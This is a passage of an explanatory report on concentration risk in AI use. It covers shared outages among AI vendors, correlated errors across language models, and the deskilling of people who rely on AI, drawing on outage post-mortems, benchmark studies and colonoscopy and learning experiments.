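In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic said the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic and its competitor, the maker of Grok, thus had the same landlord, which Grok's maker owned or was part of. A business that kept Grok as a fallback for Claude might never have thought to check for this connection.

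If Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, which complicates this explanation. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk had said SpaceXAI moved its training to another site, Colossus 2, before the lease. He did not say where the company runs Grok for users. If the two companies do use separate sites, an outage that hit both would have to involve something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network. SpaceXAI's apology mentioned only "our Memphis compute center".

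Anthropic also has other suppliers. VKTR (2026) lists agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fluidstack, though some of that capacity is not due until 2027. A company with several data centers can lose one and keep running if the others have spare capacity. Anthropic had signed the Memphis lease because it was short of capacity, so it may not have had much to spare. It has not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude.

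#### OpenAI's part

No public information connects OpenAI to Memphis, and OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain ChatGPT's failure. OpenAI had described a similar earlier case, in which a change to its own routing sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and made ChatGPT unavailable for about 40 minutes.

ITPro reports that users on the social network X theorized that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This could happen in principle. Suppose three vendors each serve 100 requests a second and can handle 125. If one fails and 40% of its users split evenly between the other two, each gets 120 requests a second, which it can handle. If two fail and 40% of their users move to the third, it gets 180 and fails too.

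A partial precedent occurred in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and the AI search service Perplexity also became unavailable, showing a message about a surge in requests. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) described the episode but gave no traffic data to show where the requests came from. Such data is also missing for September 3, so the idea that users changing services made OpenAI's problem worse remains a guess.

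#### Coincidence or common cause?

Nobody has publicly established a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that morning, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concluded that the evidence supported several overlapping outages rather than a single one, but that later findings could change that conclusion.

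Chance alone would rarely make several AI services fail at once. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each had five outages in 90 days, at random times, with total downtime matching what their owners reported. By a rough calculation, their outages would overlap about once in five years. If Grok also had five outages, of three hours each, all three would overlap about once in 550 years.

However, outages probably do not happen at random times, because more people use the services and engineers make more changes during working hours. If all outages fell within a fifty-hour working week, those of ChatGPT and Claude would overlap about once in eighteen months, and those of all three services about once in fifty years. Calculating the odds after noticing a coincidence also tends to exaggerate how unlikely it was. Still, three unrelated failures look less likely than a link between at least two of them.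 Memphis is the best candidate for that link, which Anthropic or SpaceXAI could confirm or rule out.

Whether the September 3 outages had a shared cause matters to customers choosing a fallback. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) points out that switching between models does little to help when several services fail at once. If the outages overlapped by chance, a second vendor is still a good defense. But if Claude and Grok failed because of something they share in Memphis, they could fail together again, and a vendor that uses other data centers would be a safer fallback.

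### Three failures with known causes

Engineers have explained several earlier failures in detail, and none of them began at an AI company.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers a small file describing new threats. The file called for 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

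CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers were crashing every time they started, so many could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, which took some organizations days. A hosted AI service, by contrast, comes back for everyone when the vendor fixes it.

Amazon's cloud service had an outage on October 20, 2025, after two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon restored the database in less than three hours, but many of its other services relied on it, and some took most of the day to recover. The outage also took down customers, including Perplexity.

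Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 is the closest parallel to what people suspected on September 3. The company relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which unexpectedly doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognize automated traffic. The file was then too big for the program that read it, and the program crashed. For about three hours many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with either model or with the data centers that ran them.

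Cloudflare does not fit neatly into any of the Financial Stability Board's five layers. An insurer could check that its two vendors used different models, clouds and chips, and still lose both because their traffic passed through Cloudflare. The shared fraction in the beta-factor model is therefore above zero for at least some pairs of AI vendors. A three-hour shared outage is more than three times the 53 minutes a year that two independent vendors, each down 1% of the time, would be expected to be down together.

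### The case for large vendors

Customers still have good reasons for choosing the same few companies. A large vendor can employ security specialists around the clock and fix a weakness once for all its customers. After the July 23 outage, OpenAI said it was spreading important services over more regions, automating how it moves traffic, and practicing for the loss of a region. A planning department that ran its own servers probably wouldn't do any of these things.

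The Financial Stability Board also credits outside suppliers with improving financial institutions' resilience and security. It notes that developing a comparable model would be so expensive for an institution that the choice is often between a supplier's model and none. It also warns that using too many suppliers makes systems complicated and hard to manage.

Suppose 1,000 organizations each run their own system, and each system is down 3% of the time, or 263 hours a year. They all move to one vendor that is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. Each organization now has 219 fewer hours of downtime a year, but all 1,000 are down at once for 44 hours a year, whereas before the move about 30 were down at any given moment.

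Whether sharing a vendor is worthwhile depends on whether the organizations need one another, or the same outside help, during an outage. If a thousand law firms lose their document assistant for an afternoon, each works more slowly, and it hardly matters that the outages coincide. For hospitals that send patients to one another, or insurers that would hire staff from the same agency, simultaneous failures are much worse than the same number spread over the year.

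The argument also assumes that the large vendor is more reliable. This is easier to believe of ordinary cloud services, which often promise 99.9% uptime or better, than of AI services that recently achieved 99.4% to 99.6%. For most offices, though, the relevant comparison is with the people who did the work before, who did not all stop working at the same moment.

### Would running a model locally help?

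An open-weight model that an organization runs on its own machines keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or withdraws that version, and it does not need a cloud company or Cloudflare to deliver its answers. The organization still depends on chip makers, but only to replace or add chips.

These advantages come from running the model locally. Many customers use open-weight models through a cloud service, which protects them if a single developer fails but leaves them exposed if the cloud company does. Local models also depend on software that outside programmers maintain, often for free and without a contract. The Financial Stability Board points out that financial institutions have little recourse if such software contains a serious bug.

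Cost and quality are the main obstacles. When the Board checked a public ranking of language models in July 2025, only 6 of the top 25 had open-source licenses, and closed models were more widely used. Small models need far less computing power and may be good enough to sort letters or summarize a lease, but the organization still needs somebody who can keep them running.

A local model does not need to be very reliable to be a good fallback. Suppose a small office's main vendor is down 1% of the time and its poorly maintained local model is down 3% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down for 2.6 hours a year. If the office instead used a second commercial vendor that was also down 1% of the time but shared a tenth of its failures with the first, it would be without a tool for 9.5 hours a year. The local model could be down for 39 days a year and still be about as good a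 fallback as the second vendor.

The calculation covers only whether a tool is running. The local model may write worse summaries or be too slow to handle a full day's claims, but a fallback that handles only part of the work can still prevent most of the delay. The fallback also has to be ready, which means that the office has adapted its instructions to the local model and has staff who have used it recently. A power or network failure at the office could stop both tools, but it would probably stop the rest of the work too.

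Local models can still fail in many places at once. If thousands of organizations run copies of the same model, they share its mistakes even when it is working normally. They could also install the same faulty update on the same day, as CrowdStrike's customers did, and each would have to repair its own machines. An organization can easily protect itself from a faulty update by keeping the old version until the new one has worked elsewhere for a few weeks.

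## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An insurer might have two AI assistants from different vendors each summarize every medical report. One report mentions in a footnote that the patient had the same back injury ten years ago, and both summaries leave it out. The claims handler sees that the summaries match and pays the claim. Outage monitors don't detect a problem because both services are running normally. If other insurers use the same models, they may be wrongly paying similar claims that day.

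Models have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases, often in the same way. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, these errors are harder to notice than an outage because someone monitoring the outputs sees several systems check the work and reach the same conclusion, just as they would if the systems were correct.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled this formally and showed that monoculture can do harm even without a failure that hits everyone using the algorithm at once.

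In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm does its own ranking, it may disagree with the first firm about who is best and get its own first choice. Under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.

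An independent opinion therefore has some value, and a slightly more accurate algorithm may not make up for losing it. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and can end up with worse hires on average than if neither had. If the algorithm were much more accurate, they would be better off both using it.

This model has only one vendor. Firms that use different vendors avoid the problem only if the vendors' models make different mistakes.

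### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using two public leaderboards that give many models the same multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models will often agree by being right.

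Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to about 13%, but the average pair picked the same wrong option 42% of the time.

Some matches were easy to explain, such as two closely related Meta models that chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, so a customer who bought both for safety would in effect have had one model. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

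Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same developer. According to the paper's regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this would rise to about 74%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

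Neither result establishes why models make the same mistakes. One possible reason is that companies train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods. Better models also make fewer simple mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to give those.

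The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent choices. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

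### Three models and a vote

A common defense against errors is to ask three models and accept the majority answer. Suppose the insurer asks three models whether a policy covers each of 1,000 claims, and each model is wrong on 100 of them. If the errors are independent, at least two models are wrong on 28 claims, so the vote reduces the number of errors from 100 to 28.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple way to include correlation. It treats the models as a single model on a fraction ρ of cases and as independent on the rest. If each model's error rate is *p* and an independent vote would be wrong at a rate *E*, the vote's actual error rate is

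(1 − ρ)*E* + ρ*p*

Here *p* is 10% and *E* is 2.8%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Claims the vote gets wrong | Claims all three models get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 51 |
| 0.77 | 83 | 77 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the vote loses half its benefit. The last column matters if the insurer has a person review the claims on which the models disagree. With independent errors, one model disagrees on 27 of the 28 claims that the vote gets wrong, so a reviewer has a chance to correct them. At a correlation of 0.77, 77 of the 83 wrong decisions are unanimous, so nobody reviews them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) makes the more general point that polling several models works only if their errors are at most weakly correlated.

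Tests on real tasks suggest that voting helps, though less than it would if models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote three versions of the same program. A majority vote among the versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes an experiment from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), in which combining different models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected from independent failures. All twelve models in that experiment benefited more from being combined with other models than with extra copies of themselves. But the best pair was 97% reliable, while one of its members was 98% reliable alone. A buyer with one clearly better model may therefore gain nothing by letting weaker ones outvote it.

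### How much agreement is too much?

The problem is older than language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is about doctors who use AI, describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One possible explanation, from a theory published the year before, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing in common will tend to fail on the same ones.

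The same argument applies to AI models. Suppose two unrelated models never miss an easy question but miss 40% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 20% of the time. Both will be wrong on 8% of questions, twice the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters. They took data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and reanalyzed it with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied the method to every answer option, so it could also account for wrong options that nearly every model tends to choose. In most cases, the excess agreement then shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

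This could mean that the models are more independent than they seemed, but a second experiment suggests that the method may hide their similarity. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem unusually alike, because the method had labeled the questions they all missed as "hard". When the researchers added other companies' models, some of those questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the similarity reappeared. If every available model shares a blind spot, this method cannot distinguish it from a difficult question. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

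Researchers could not determine whether a monoculture exists among the models on HELM. They concluded that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face, which has a wider variety of models, because the models there formed clusters that seemed to reflect who built them and what they were built from.

An insurer estimating its losses does not need to know why two assistants made the same mistake. If both miss a footnote, the loss is the same whether the footnote was hard to interpret or their developers used the same training data. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because a model with a different origin may catch a mistake that comes from shared training but will probably struggle with a report that is hard for everyone. It also matters when deciding whether to blame AI, since twelve human readers might have missed the same footnote.

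### The study of 67 models

*Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety*, a 2026 trade article from TeckNexus, warned buyers that leading models "increasingly fail together". It was describing Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models from 21 providers.

The paper's theoretical argument is that a system that asks several models and returns one of their answers cannot be right when they are all wrong. The rate at which this happens therefore limits how much any method of choosing among them can help. Comparing models two at a time does not reveal that rate. For example, if three models are each wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

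The June version reported that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 questions from the mathematics test MATH-500, more than twice the rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models. In September, Chen's correction, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reported that all 17 were evaluation errors. Sixteen came from faulty grading, including reference answers that no response could match, and one came from a truncated answer. The audit also found no question that every model failed on the tests of harder mathematics, graduate-level science or competitive programming. On a broader test, it found one such question out of 124, which reviewers thought was ambiguous.

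"Increasingly" was also misleading. In the June paper, the gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models Chen compared at once, not over time.

The correction removes the evidence that the 67 models share blind spots in mathematics, but it is little help in judging whether an insurer's two assistants make the same mistakes. A question doesn't count as a shared blind spot if even one of the 67 models gets it right. Two particular models could therefore often be wrong together while one of the other 65 was right, and the insurer would not know which model to trust.

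Faulty grading could also affect the findings of Kim and colleagues. If a leaderboard's answer key is wrong, models that all choose the correct answer will seem to share a mistake. This would make more accurate models look more alike than they are, though the paper doesn't show how large the effect might be.

### Rejected by everyone

Researchers have studied how shared errors affect people most closely in hiring. Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. A single model's predictions also varied somewhat with the wording of the prompt.

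Evidence from actual hiring is more worrying, but it concerns many employers using one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions through pymetrics, which screens applicants for employers. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected for all four, significantly more than if the decisions had been independent. A comparison with similar hiring data suggests that the shared system was at least partly responsible. Weak applicants would often be rejected four times anyway, but where employers shared no algorithm, the results were close to what independent decisions would produce. The result covers a minority of applicants, since at least three-quarters of the people in the data applied only once.

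Researchers disagree about whether such exclusion makes society worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whichever algorithms employers use. Monoculture may still be unfair because fewer people have any chance of being hired. It does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market modeled in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). When Kim and colleagues simulated firms with one vacancy each, hired applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from.

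These defenses apply only when people compete for a fixed number of places. A wrongly rejected candidate leaves a job for somebody else, but when a bad summary leads an insurer to wrongly deny a claim, no other claimant gets the money. If ten insurers make the same mistake, the harm is ten times as large.

### Do people pick up the models' errors?

A shared mistake could also spread through people who consult AI before making up their own minds. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible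 forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But by the usual formula, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives the figure as 1.3.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

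This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, which were much less accurate than the forecasters themselves. The models are now several generations old. A claims handler who cannot interpret a medical report has much more reason to trust an AI summary of it.

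Before ChatGPT existed, the human forecasters tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same subjects as the models. The comparison covers only five subjects, but it fits the idea that models learn some of their biases from human writing. A human reviewer may therefore share some of a model's biases.

### Silent degradation

Many organizations can also start making the same mistake on the same day because their vendor retrained a model, edited the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or moved customers to a cheaper version. This is called silent degradation when the product keeps its name and uptime but some customers' results get worse.

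The change may be an improvement for most customers. If people complain that summaries are too long, the vendor might shorten them. Law firms could be pleased, and the vendor's tests could show higher satisfaction, even though the assistant now leaves out more footnotes from medical reports.

Suppose the share of summaries that omit something important rises from 1% to 3%. An insurer that rechecks 20 summaries a week would expect to find six omissions in the next ten weeks instead of two, and might reasonably attribute the first few to chance. If it handles 100 claims a day, those ten weeks would produce about 100 extra omissions. Ten insurers of the same size using the same assistant would have about 1,000 extra omissions in total. Comparing error rates would not help them much, because all ten would see similar rates and might think they were normal.

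A fixed test would reveal the change much sooner. If the insurer kept 500 old reports with known answers and ran them through the assistant every night, the number of omissions would jump from about five to about 15 after the change. Some vendors let customers stay on one version for a while, so they have time to test the new one before switching. An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines stays the same until the insurer changes it.

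It is hard to know how often silent degradation does serious harm. Customers who don't test for it may never notice it, and those who do test have little reason to publish what they find.

### What a second vendor buys

An insurer that uses AI assistants from two vendors can detect when one gets worse without warning. If the two usually disagree on 5% of reports and suddenly disagree on 8%, one of them has probably changed. This works only if the insurer keeps running both and somebody looks at the disagreements.

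Using a different model seems to matter more for catching ordinary errors than using a different vendor. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using two different models reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons, but using different vendors made no further measurable difference. Separate vendors still matter for protection against outages.

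Buyers may be able to choose better combinations of models by measuring how they differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looked for it among 38 existing models by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which shows how much structure the answers share. Pairs that shared less structure tended to choose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of benchmarks. When groups of five models voted, the groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, which is useful but well short of the gain that independence would provide.

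A more direct method is to test both products on the buyer's own work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that each hospital or clinic do this before adopting a model, because how much the models' errors overlap depends on the task, the mix of cases and the model version. If each of the insurer's two assistants makes mistakes on 50 of 500 old reports, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about five of the same reports. If both are wrong on 30, the second assistant can expose only 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever either vendor changed its model.

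If the models' mistakes overlap heavily, adding a third model may help less than adding a different kind of check. A simple program could search each report for earlier injuries and flag any that the summary leaves out. A trained reader could catch other omissions, as long as the insurer still employs one who regularly reads reports.

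## Do people lose the skills they would need without AI?

If the planning department loses its AI assistant, the old checklist for sorting letters of objection will help only if the planners can still use it. A manual fallback depends mostly on people who know how to do the work, and an organization can keep the same number of staff, with the same job titles, long after most of them have lost that ability.

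A planner who sorted letters for ten years and then left the job to the assistant for three may have forgotten which objections the department has to answer. This loss of ability through disuse is called deskilling. A planner who joined last month never learned the skill, because the assistant was already sorting the letters. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire the skill to notice when it is wrong. It also says there is no direct evidence yet of deskilling in that profession.

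Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a tool's output without checking it because it is usually right. This is different from losing a skill. A claims handler who relies on AI summaries of medical reports, but can still read the reports well, would go back to reading them if the AI stopped working. The two problems are connected, though, because people who stop checking also stop practicing. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, lists automation bias as one mechanism that leads to deskilling.

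### "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to human operators, who usually watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch get no practice, so those who were once experienced may be beginners again by the time they are needed. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

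Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. When automation rarely fails, operators rarely have to step in, so they get little practice. If a tool fails one day a year, for example, its users get only one day of practice a year. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

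She proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. She drew on research into memory and attention, but gave no general estimate of how quickly people lose skills or how much practice would be enough. Researchers have only recently begun to measure skill loss from AI use.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

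In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used this rate to look for deskilling at four Polish centers. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some patients but not for others.

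*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results of a study in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 examinations without AI. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

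Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the drop. The review mentions changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends. This is more plausible because even with AI switched on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had AI. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the six-point drop has nothing to do with skill.

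The journal published several letters in response. Levartovsky and Kopylov described an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. They took this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically, which would explain how the habit of searching could weaken. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggested that doctors might be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

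In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real. They also raised the possibility that existing trials overstate the benefit of AI, because using it may make doctors worse at working without it. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they used AI, and find them in 30% with it. If using AI has reduced their unaided rate to 22%, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will show a gain of eight percentage points, when the real improvement is two.

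### Later studies of the same skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. This measure is rougher than the adenoma rate because it relies on doctors' estimates of size and does not account for whether a laboratory identifies the polyp as an adenoma.

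| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because they would have been improving with practice anyway, their patients changed between phases, and three of the doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

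The Norwegian data also indicate roughly how much the mix of patients would have to change to explain the Polish result. Doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, compared with 30% of those who came because of symptoms. To lower the overall rate by six points, the share of follow-up patients would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points. That would be a very large change in a few months, although several smaller changes in the mix could add up to the same effect.

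The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, that is only partly reassuring for a hospital that counts on its doctors as a fallback, because they would be at their worst on the first day of an outage and improve as it went on.

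A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI held up after AI came into use. Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. More worryingly, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI, perhaps because the AI's boxes draw attention to tiny, trivial growths. If so, the problem would be how doctors use the tool, and it could arise even if they lost no skill.

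### Learning a skill with AI

The Polish doctors could all do the job before AI arrived. For people who are still learning, researchers have run randomized experiments, which give clearer evidence about cause and effect.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Both researchers worked on the trial at Anthropic. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

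According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time on the second task.

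Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all their code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they were slow and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers might have done well however they used the assistant. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered later. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which need fewer instructions and so give users less to think about.

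*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, run in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that it covered about fifty classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practiced with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version called GPT Tutor, and some with only their textbooks and notes. The students then took an exam without any help.

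| Practiced with | Practice grade, compared with textbook group | Exam grade, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Tutor used the same underlying model as the plain chatbot. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the tutor included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. This largely prevented the loss, but the students' large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. Anyone who judged their ability by their practice grades would have greatly overestimated it. The students were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, and a manager who sees only an AI-assisted trainee's finished work could easily make the same mistake.

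Two other studies suggest that the effort people make matters more than whether they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI available on request. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no clear difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those on the rosters of elite competitions. Neither result proves that effort was the cause, since more motivated people may both work harder and learn faster.

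AI can also leave people more skilled than they would have been without it. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which surgical trainees practiced stitching a kidney wound with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. The trainees still made every stitch themselves, and they did better than the control group even when the guidance was off. There is no evidence on whether the same is true of colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews five trials and concludes that AI helps these doctors find more adenomas, but it names the effect on their later work without AI as the priority question for research.

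### The accounting firm that switched off its software

Experiments on individuals leave out much of what happens in an organization, where colleagues can help each other, managers can require training, and people resign. The closest evidence about an organization comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, identified by the pseudonym AccComp.

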